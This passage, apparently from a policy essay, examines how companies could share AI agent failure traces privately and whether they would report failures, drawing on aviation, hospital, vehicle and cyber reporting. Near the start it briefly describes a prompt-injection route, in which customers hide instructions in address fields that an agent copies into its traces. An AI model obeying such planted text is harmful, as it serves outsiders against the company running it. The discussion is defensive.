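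The risk to any one person seems small for Anthropic's consumer data. A similar system for business traces might be easier to attack, because agents read text that outsiders have written. For example, a customer could put hidden instructions in an address field, and the retailer's agent could copy them into its trace.

### Queries that leave the data where it is

A company can also run outsiders' questions on its own systems and send back only the results. Anthropic tried this in 2026 with teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR. Each team wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations. The raw data stayed on Anthropic's servers, and the researchers received totals and group descriptions. The Stanford team found that people delegated consequential tasks to Claude in over half of the conversations. Anthropic could review the results for privacy, misuse, confidential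 information and accuracy, but otherwise had no say in the findings.

Anthropic reports that the pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time. Its employees checked every group description by hand and altered or withheld less than 5% of them. Mistakes in the questions were also hard to catch, because the researchers couldn't read the conversations. They practised on a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's traffic. Anthropic dropped one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording was at fault.

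The pilot used no data from Team, Enterprise or API customers, so it is evidence that the method can work for consumer chats, but not yet for business traces. The method could still suit the retailer well, because a query could also cover its backup log and support tickets. A researcher might ask how many runs deleted more than 1,000 records and led to a restoration within a week, then how many of those deleted records shared an address but not a first name. The answers would reveal the household problem, but only a researcher who already suspected it would think to ask the second question.

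Totals can also reveal information about individuals. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70% of users showed low frustration and 29% medium. Even if the system hides the last category because it is too small, readers can work out that one user was highly frustrated.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy prevents this kind of deduction by adding random noise to results. It limits how much any one record can change what the public sees. Let D be a set of records and D′ the same set with one record added or removed. A method M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

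Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the privacy protection, and a smaller value means stronger protection. δ (delta) allows a tiny chance of a larger leak, and can be zero.

Suppose an observability vendor counts how many of its 200 retail customers had a wrongful mass deletion last quarter. The true answer is 12, or 11 without our retailer. The vendor adds random noise from a Laplace distribution centred on zero, with a scale of 1/ε. With ε = 1, the published number will be between 9 and 15 about 95% of the time. Any given result is at most e (about 2.7) times as likely with the retailer in the data as without it. With ε = 0.1, the noise is ten times larger, which is too much for the count to be useful.

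This example protects whole companies because each one adds at most 1 to the count. If the vendor counted incidents instead, and one company could add 40, the noise would have to be 40 times larger for the same protection. Repeated questions also weaken the protection, since people can average out the noise. Ten answers at ε = 1 have a combined ε of up to 10.

Statistical agencies already use differential privacy for counts, but applying it to summaries of conversations is harder and still at the research stage. *Urania* (2025) introduced the first differentially private system for this, which builds its summaries from keywords that several conversations share. *CALLIOPE* (2026) uses a model to list each conversation's keywords, counts them, and proposes topics from the most common ones. Neither would be likely to find the retailer's mistake. The keywords might include "duplicate" and "customer",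 but "household" may never appear in the trace, since the model failed to identify one.

Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on *Urania* with ε = 25, a setting so weak that the formula allows a result to be about 72 billion times as likely with a given record as without it. Even so, the cautious attack on Claude models was right only 48% of the time, compared with 100% against Clio. So the noise helps in practice, but *Urania* covers topics less well than a system without noise.

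### Rare failures are the hardest to share

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding rare events, even very serious ones. If each group must contain at least 50 conversations, the retailer's run could appear only among other clean-ups, under a title such as "merge duplicate customer records". A separate group for agents that confuse households with people would need 50 conversations in which that happened, from enough different accounts. After the Imperial College audit, Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially, which will improve privacy but hide more failures.

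When Anthropic looks for abuse, it turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised employees can trace results back to accounts. These safety runs include some API traffic. This is a reasonable way to find rare events, but, much like sharing full logs under contract, it relies on trusting the people who see the results.

Differential privacy has the same limit by design. Suppose our retailer was the only company with a wrongful deletion, so the true count is 1 instead of 0. With ε = 1, the published number will be above 0.5 about 70% of the time if the failure happened and 30% of the time if it didn't. The noise that keeps anyone from being confident that the retailer had a failure also keeps a regulator from being confident that any company did.

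A rare failure can also identify the company. If customers complained online about losing their accounts, readers could easily identify the retailer from a report that it operates in France and California and deleted 1,200 accounts. The company can leave out those details and still tell engineers that the model treated a shared address as proof that two accounts were duplicates. That mistake could happen at thousands of companies. Hiding the company's identity is harder when the cause is something only that company has, such as unusual software it wrote for itself.

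| Method | Does the household mistake survive? | Does the late discovery survive? | What could still leak | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full log under contract | Yes | If the retailer attaches its tickets | Everything in the log | Yes, with legal work |
| Redacted trace | If the labels are consistent | If the retailer attaches its tickets | Missed details, unusual households, business plans | Yes, with a human check |
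| Rerun with invented customers | If the model repeats it | If the retailer adds a note | The application maker's instructions | Yes |
| Incident form | If the retailer has found the cause | Yes | The size and timing of the failure | Yes, but no exchange specialises in such failures |
| Grouped summary | Almost certainly not | No | Little, unless someone plants text | Yes for common tasks, not for rare failures |
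| Query inside the company | If somebody asks about it | If the query includes tickets | Small totals | Piloted on consumer data, proposed for businesses |
| Differentially private count | Only if it is what the vendor counts | Only if it is what the vendor counts | Very little, with a low ε | Yes for counts; research stage for summaries |

The retailer's best choice today is probably a form with a trace from a rerun attached. The retailer can use the form to explain what happened and how people found out, and an engineer can check the explanation against the trace.

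### Data protection and confidentiality

Under the GDPR, the retailer needs a legal basis even to anonymise its logs, because anonymising is a use of personal data. If it anonymises them as part of the same activity and for the same purpose, the EDPB presumes that the original basis still applies. The retailer could probably argue that fixing its own agent meets this test. Helping other companies avoid the mistake looks more like a new purpose, which the retailer would have to justify separately.

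The retailer must also tell customers who will receive their data. The EU's top court has held that an organisation collecting personal data must do this even if the recipient won't be able to identify the people concerned. The retailer's privacy notice would therefore need to mention the exchange or university before the retailer collects data it plans to share.

Some of this could change. The consultation on the anonymisation draft ran until October 30, and EU lawmakers were discussing the definition of personal data, according to the law firm SKW Schwarz. Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions* reports that the board has also drafted guidelines on using personal data for scientific research. The guidelines may clarify when a university can study a company's traces.

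Privacy law protects people, so sharing a trace with no personal data in it can still break a promise to a business client. If an application maker serves only three banks, anyone reading a trace about mortgage approvals can narrow the client down to those three, even with its name removed. This is why Anthropic's rules for sharing research data count the exposure of a company's unannounced plans as a harm. A company that shares traces also risks losing trade secret protection, because EU and US law protect a secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The company can still meet that requirement if it shares traces through an exchange bound by confidentiality, but not if it puts them in a public database.

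### When a court orders disclosure

Any log that a company keeps may become evidence. In the best-known example, the New York Times and other news organisations sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their articles.

In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered consumer chats and API customers without zero data retention, so it overrode deletion schedules that some businesses relied on. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended that September, with some exceptions, but it still had to keep the logs it had already saved.

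In the second dispute, Wang ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to produce 20 million anonymised logs. A protective order already restricted who could see the logs, and OpenAI had not explained how producing them would still endanger users' privacy, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). OpenAI had offered to search the logs and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected that offer and the privacy objection on January 5, 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

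The dispute continued after the ruling, with the news organisations saying that OpenAI's redactions had made the data unfit for analysis (Darth Sahara, 2026, *OpenAI оказалась под угрозой жёстких санкций из-за сокрытия улик*). In July they asked the judge to punish OpenAI for deleting logs and for hiding, over two years, that it had tools to search them (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). They also alleged that OpenAI had already built a database of about 78 million anonymised chats for its own use (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*). It is unclear whether the judge has ruled on the request. In early November the court had still not ruled on summary judgment in the copyright case (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

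The case shows that anonymising logs doesn't keep them out of court, and may make it easier for a judge to order their release. But the 20 million logs excluded ChatGPT Enterprise conversations, temporary chats and chats that users had deleted, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. So the case doesn't show how readily a court would order a business to hand over its agents' traces.

Sharing logs can also lead to a lawsuit. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI let outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, as Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports. The retailer's customers could bring a similar complaint if they learned that a university had read their records.

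If the 20 customers who lost their accounts threaten to sue in the US, the retailer generally has to keep the relevant trace, even if its software would normally delete it after 14 days. The customers' lawyers can ask for that trace whether or not the retailer has shared it. If the retailer gives a copy to an exchange, the lawyers can also seek it there, along with whatever the retailer wrote about the cause. A rerun with invented customers would contain nobody's personal data, but a form in which the retailer admits the agent had no check on mass deletions could still help the customers' case.

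## Would companies report, and would the reports be used?

The retailer has a good reason not to file a form that could help customers sue it. Participants in the NIST workshops complained more generally that companies lack incentives to report AI failures. Other industries have had this problem for decades. Their experience suggests that a legal duty to report produces some reports, often late or incomplete, and that people volunteer a great many if they trust that nobody will punish them. The reports then do good only if somebody has the time to investigate and the power to fix the fault.

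### The company's decision

A company that cares only about money should report a failure when

B + qF > c + pL

Here B is what the company gains from reporting, such as advice on a fix. F is the penalty for not reporting, and q is the chance that an authority finds out. On the other side, c is the cost of preparing the report, p is the chance that it leads to a legal claim the company would otherwise have avoided, and L is the loss from that claim.

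Suppose a law required the retailer to report its 1,200 deleted accounts. In this invented example, B is $2,000, F is $500,000, c is $5,000 and L is $2 million. If p is 2%, the expected loss from a claim is $40,000, and adding c brings the cost of reporting to $45,000. Subtracting the $2,000 benefit leaves $43,000, so the retailer should report only if q is above 43,000 ÷ 500,000, or 8.6%. If confidentiality cuts p to 0.2%, the cost of reporting falls to $9,000 and the threshold for q falls to 1.4%.

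The table shows how high q must be if the authority also offers a shorter form that costs $500 to fill in.

| | $5,000 form | $500 form |
|---|---|---|
| 2% chance of a claim | 8.6% | 7.7% |
| 0.2% chance of a claim | 1.4% | 0.5% |

On these figures, confidentiality matters far more than the length of the form, because most of the cost of reporting comes from the fear of a claim.

If reporting is voluntary, F is zero and q doesn't matter. Even with confidentiality and the short form, the retailer would expect to spend $4,500 to gain $2,000, so it wouldn't report. After a near miss in which no customer lost an account, nobody has much to sue over, so a report that costs $500 is worth filing for the $2,000 benefit. A voluntary exchange might therefore get many reports of near misses, as long as they were cheap to file, but few reports of failures that hurt somebody.

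The formula leaves out reputation, which can discourage or encourage reporting. A news story about the deleted accounts might cost the retailer more than a lawsuit, but a story about a cover-up might cost even more. The formula also treats the company as one person, though the manager who decides may worry mostly about their own job. And B doesn't include what other companies gain. If the report saved 50 other retailers $20,000 each, the retailer that wrote it would get none of that $1 million.

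Failures that nobody noticed are a bigger gap in the reports. A company can't report a failure it doesn't know about, whether it faces a penalty or is promised confidentiality.

### How aviation gets pilots to report

The best-known confidential reporting system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), opened in April 1976. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces it to a crash that followed a near miss at another airline. In the autumn of 1974, an airline crew approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and narrowly missed a mountaintop. The airline warned its own pilots but had no way to pass the details to pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake in the same place and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board.

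The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, pays for the system, but NASA runs it. The FAA recognised that people wouldn't trust a programme run by the agency that punishes them, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners.

Anyone involved in aviation can report. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695 of the 8,846 reports NASA received in February 2026. Private pilots, flight attendants, air traffic controllers, mechanics and dispatchers sent most of the others. NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, up from about 400 when the system began, and has received over 2.3 million in total.

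Reporters get limited immunity in return. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* quotes the FAA's conditions. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years
- the pilot sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have

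Two analysts screen each report within five working days and may phone the reporter to clarify something. They combine several reports of one event into a single record. NASA removes the identifying details, returns the strip with the reporter's name as proof of filing, and destroys the original. Reports that receive a full analysis go into a public database.

If a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it, but can't order them to do so. It has sent more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted "X" that pilots could miss in bad weather. After another, an FAA office found that two charts gave different directions for the same holding pattern and set a date for correcting them.

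The reports have also contributed to larger changes. NASA says they had considerable influence on the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight. It says they also played a part in the origins of collision-warning equipment and in the training that teaches crews to question each other's decisions.

NASA is describing its own programme, and it acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the reports have prevented. It doesn't verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. But the changes it names are specific, and the number of reports alone shows that people will report their own mistakes under the right conditions.

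Protection seems to be one of those conditions. Controllers sent about 1% of the reports until they got a protected programme of their own, which began passing copies to NASA in November 2009. Their share then rose to about 10%, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, and officials said the reports had also become more candid and detailed. Some of the rise may be due to the programme sending copies to NASA, rather than to controllers reporting more.

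### Hospitals and the makers of medical devices

AI deployers would probably behave more like hospitals than like pilots, because hospitals also use other companies' products and see the harm first. The inspector general of the US health department examined the care of 770 Medicare patients and found that 299 had suffered harm. Investigators then surveyed the hospitals about these events and got answers on 266, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025). About 49% of the events were missing from the hospitals' own reporting systems, and it was unclear whether another 16% had been recorded.

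HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* explains that in many cases staff didn't consider the event to be harm, or recording it wasn't standard practice. The retailer's staff might similarly regard a wrong answer from an AI model as a nuisance. Hospitals have improved since 2012, when, according to TechTarget, the inspector general found that they missed 86% of such events.

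Hospitals had recorded 94 events, and federal or state rules required them to report 15 of these to an outside body. They reported five of the 15 (33%) and volunteered seven of the other 79 (9%), according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. This suggests that a duty to report helps but falls well short of ensuring full compliance. Because only 15 events had to be reported, the 33% is imprecise, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. If the 94 events come from the same 266, as seems likely from the numbers, outside bodies heard about fewer than one in 20 of the 266.

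Other evidence on hospitals is similar. After several prominent safety problems with medical devices, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected 17 hospitals in late 2015 and found that 12 had failed to promptly report deaths or injuries linked to devices, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Faults 12 Hospitals For Failing To Disclose Injuries, Deaths*. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health workers. About 45% had come across an adverse event involving a device, and about 17% had reported one, though the results varied greatly between surveys.

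Manufacturers do better, at least with the events they report. They must generally tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that a device has malfunctioned or may have contributed to a death or serious injury. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* summarises a study of 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. About 71% arrived on time, 4.5% were up to five months late and 9.1% were later than that. Most of the others had missing or invalid dates. Of the reports with usable dates, 84% were on time. The headline figure of over 1.2 million reports that missed the deadline seems to include the undated ones.

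Three manufacturers were responsible for more than half of the late reports, so the FDA could fix much of the problem by pursuing a few companies. The researchers made a similar point in MedTech Dive, warning that weak enforcement may lead manufacturers to think the FDA will tolerate lateness. The study couldn't count events that manufacturers never reported.

The FDA's reports on AI devices are harder to learn from. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, matched 943 reports to 823 such devices, covering 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports. Those devices might be bad, or their makers might be unusually conscientious. It's impossible to tell which from the data, because they don't include how often people used each device.

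None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 32% had no date. About 73% didn't show whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. Two reports concerned deaths, but in both cases the reporter said the device had not been responsible. The FDA's categories of "malfunction", "injury" and "death" also fit AI badly, because none describes a system that works well overall but poorly for one group of patients. The retailer's failure would be just as hard to classify, since its agent carried out a valid command without error.

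Finding the relevant reports is also slow. According to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, regulators' naming systems for devices have no codes for AI, so researchers had to screen many records by hand. An AI incident form that left out the model's name and version would create the same problem.

### Crashes of automated vehicles

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has collected crash reports on automated vehicles since 2021. Its order covers 106 named companies and applies when an automated driving or driver-assistance system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. Companies have five days to report the most serious crashes, including any in which somebody dies or goes to hospital. They report less serious crashes of automated vehicles monthly. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA expects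 about 9,600 reports and updates a year, each taking about two hours of work by an engineer, managers and a lawyer.

Even large manufacturers miss the deadlines. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla, which had filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes, when the rules generally allowed one or five days. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed, according to Claims Journal (2025). In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA called such reports critical to its monitoring for defects.

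NHTSA says reports on driver assistance have informed numerous investigations. It doesn't require anyone outside the company to verify a report, because that would cause delay, but it compares the reports with police records, news stories and drivers' complaints. A company that hides a crash therefore runs a real risk of discovery, so q in the formula is fairly high. The retailer's failure left no police record, so q would be close to zero unless a customer complained to a regulator.

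After reading thousands of reports, NHTSA narrowed the order. It no longer requires two companies to report the same crash unless they have different information, and it no longer requires reports of many minor collisions because those reports rarely led to further action. NHTSA also refused requests to add near misses and total mileage. This makes sense for an agency looking for defects to investigate, but it means the reports can't show which company's cars are safest.

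### Cyberattacks

Estimates of how many victims report cyberattacks vary widely by source. In a survey by the security firm Sophos (2024), 97% of organisations hit by ransomware said they had contacted law enforcement or another official body. But the FBI's director estimated that only about 20% of the victims of Hive, a ransomware gang, had reported a problem to law enforcement, according to Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023). The FBI had spent seven months inside Hive's systems, where it could see who the victims were.

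The two figures cover different victims, and Sophos counted contact with any official body. Still, the FBI's figure is better evidence of what companies do, because it doesn't rely on their own accounts. A survey asking deployers whether they would report AI failures would probably also overstate how many would.

Companies sometimes stay silent even when reporting seems to save money. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg cites an IBM report in which ransomware victims that involved law enforcement contained the breach 16 days sooner and saved about $1 million on average. Yet only 40% of victims involved law enforcement in 2025, down from 53% in 2024. If B were $1 million, it would outweigh everything else in the formula. Perhaps companies don't know about the benefit, or fear publicity more than the cost. Better-prepared companies may also be more likely to involve law enforcement, and would have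 saved the money anyway.

Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring critical-infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents, but the rule that would put it into effect was still waiting for White House review in November 2026 (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). The responsible agency, CISA, was due to finish the rule in autumn 2025 but was inviting comments on it again in February 2026 (the law firm Wiley, *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, 2026).

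Businesses prefer voluntary sharing with legal protection. In November 2026, associations of infrastructure operators asked Congress for a ten-year renewal of the main US law on sharing cyber threat information (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). The law shields companies from some lawsuits over what they share, but it covers only information about threats and defences, so it wouldn't protect a report about a mistaken clean-up.

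### What carries over to AI

The retailer lacks much of what makes aviation's reporting system work. A pilot who reports a confusing chart may have to fly the same approach next week, but the retailer's managers face no such danger. Most of the harm falls on the 20 customers who lost their accounts.

The FAA can also offer pilots something valuable, a promise not to suspend their licences. The retailer doesn't need a licence to use AI, so a regulator has much less to waive. The retailer's main worry is claims from its customers, and a promise like the FAA's, which covers only the regulator's own penalties, wouldn't protect it from those. To give companies similar protection, a legislature would have to restrict how claimants could use the reports, or the exchange would have to follow NASA's example and destroy the link between a report and the company that sent it.

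Reporting by individuals may be the part of the aviation system that carries over best. The engineer who restored the accounts knows what went wrong, wouldn't have to pay the customers' claims, and might be glad to spend ten minutes describing the failure to an outside body. But they could be fired for sharing company secrets, so the scheme would need the employer's agreement or legal protection. It would also suit shadow AI if employers promised not to discipline people who reported promptly.

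If individuals don't report failures themselves, hospitals seem the most realistic precedent. We should then expect deployers to miss many failures, report a minority of those they are required to report, and volunteer very few of the others. Deployers might be better than hospitals at recording failures, because their software keeps traces automatically. But a trace that wrongly records a success doesn't help until somebody notices the mistake.

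The precedent from cars is more encouraging, but it depends on the manufacturer having the data. An automated car's sensors and cameras record a crash in detail, and the manufacturer can usually get the recording. A duty to report would be easy to enforce on a hundred or so large AI developers, but they have no such recording of their customers' failures.

### Too many reports, or too many copies of one

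A reporting system can receive more reports than it can fully process. In an older article by InvestigateWest, the director of ASRS said its funding had been flat since 1997 while the number of reports kept breaking records. About ten part-time experts looked at every report within three days but fully processed only 20% of them.

If 100,000 companies each sent one report of an AI failure a month, the total would be ten times what NASA receives. At 15 minutes per report, a first reading would take 25,000 hours a month, or full-time work for about 160 people.

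AI models can now do much of this reading. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million flagged transcripts in its search for incidents, and an incident form is much shorter than most transcripts. People would still have to check how the models sorted the reports, especially unusual ones, which a model might put in a familiar category. But overload is a weaker objection to collecting reports than it was when people had to read every one.

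Duplicate reports need more care than they do in other industries. When three pilots report one near collision, NASA can merge the reports because they describe a single event. But suppose 3,000 companies use the same model on customer records, and each reports that the model mistook a household for one person. Those are 3,000 events with one cause. An exchange could open one case for the fault, count every report towards it and examine a few in detail. Deleting the duplicates would lose the exchange's best evidence of how widespread the fault is, and investigating every report separately would waste most of its effort.

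To do that, the exchange would need to know that the reports concern the same model. But a company may not know which version it was using if the application maker switched models without telling it. CISA has a similar problem linking reports of cyberattacks. It changed its incident form in November 2026 to cut duplicate questions and to help analysts spot incidents that might be linked and decide which reports to read first, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*.

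### Who would investigate

Organizations may collect reports without acting on them. HHS OIG found that hospitals investigated few of the harm events they recorded, and even fewer led to improvements.

An exchange's staff could do some investigating by buying ordinary access to the model, rerunning the task with invented customers, and varying the instructions to find out what triggers the mistake. This would work only while the developer still sold that version, and developers retire old versions regularly. The test could also fail to reproduce a fault that lay in the application maker's software.

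The developer has the staff to investigate, and only it can examine the model's training and internal activity or change the model. But it has an interest in blaming the customer's instructions, which will sometimes be the real cause. A public agency would be more independent, though it might struggle to hire enough people. In September 2026, CISA was still trying to fill hundreds of critical vacancies while it finished its reporting rule (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*).

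NASA's alerts offer a workable model for dividing the work between the exchange and developers. The exchange would confirm that the failure was real and repeatable, then send the case to a named person at the developer, with a copy to the application maker. It would publish any replies, or note that there were none, without naming the retailer. Like NASA, it couldn't force a fix, but a developer that hadn't publicly answered 3,000 reports about one model would be under pressure to explain itself to its customers.

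### Insurers and purchasing contracts

A large customer can demand reports without waiting for a new AI law. The US government is close to finishing rules that will require contractors handling sensitive but unclassified information to report breaches within 72 hours and meet federal security standards (Starks, 2026, *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*). For a company that depends on government work, losing a contract could be worse than a fine, so this raises F considerably. The rules concern breaches of information, so they would not cover most mistakes by an AI agent.

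Contracts of this kind require a supplier to report to its customer. The retailer is the customer, and it would need to report its failure in the other direction, to the application maker and the model developer. An application maker could require such reports in its terms, but it would be reluctant to punish a paying customer for not reporting.

Insurers might have more influence over whether companies report. Liability policies commonly require the policyholder to give prompt notice of anything likely to lead to a claim, and a company that says nothing may lose its cover. An insurer with thousands of business customers could also notice that several had lost accounts in the same way. But it has no obvious reason to tell a model developer, and it may advise the policyholder not to admit anything in writing. If premiums rise after each notice, companies will keep small failures to themselves,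 much as drivers pay for a dented bumper instead of claiming. There is little public evidence on how this works for AI failures.

Paying for reports may be simpler. With confidentiality and the short form, the retailer expected to spend $4,500 to gain $2,000. A credit of slightly more than $2,500 on its bill from the application maker or the model developer would make a voluntary report worthwhile, and that is a small amount for a fault that could affect thousands of customers. The developer would need to limit payment to failures it could reproduce and hadn't already heard about, because otherwise it would soon be paying for 3,000 reports of the same household mistake.
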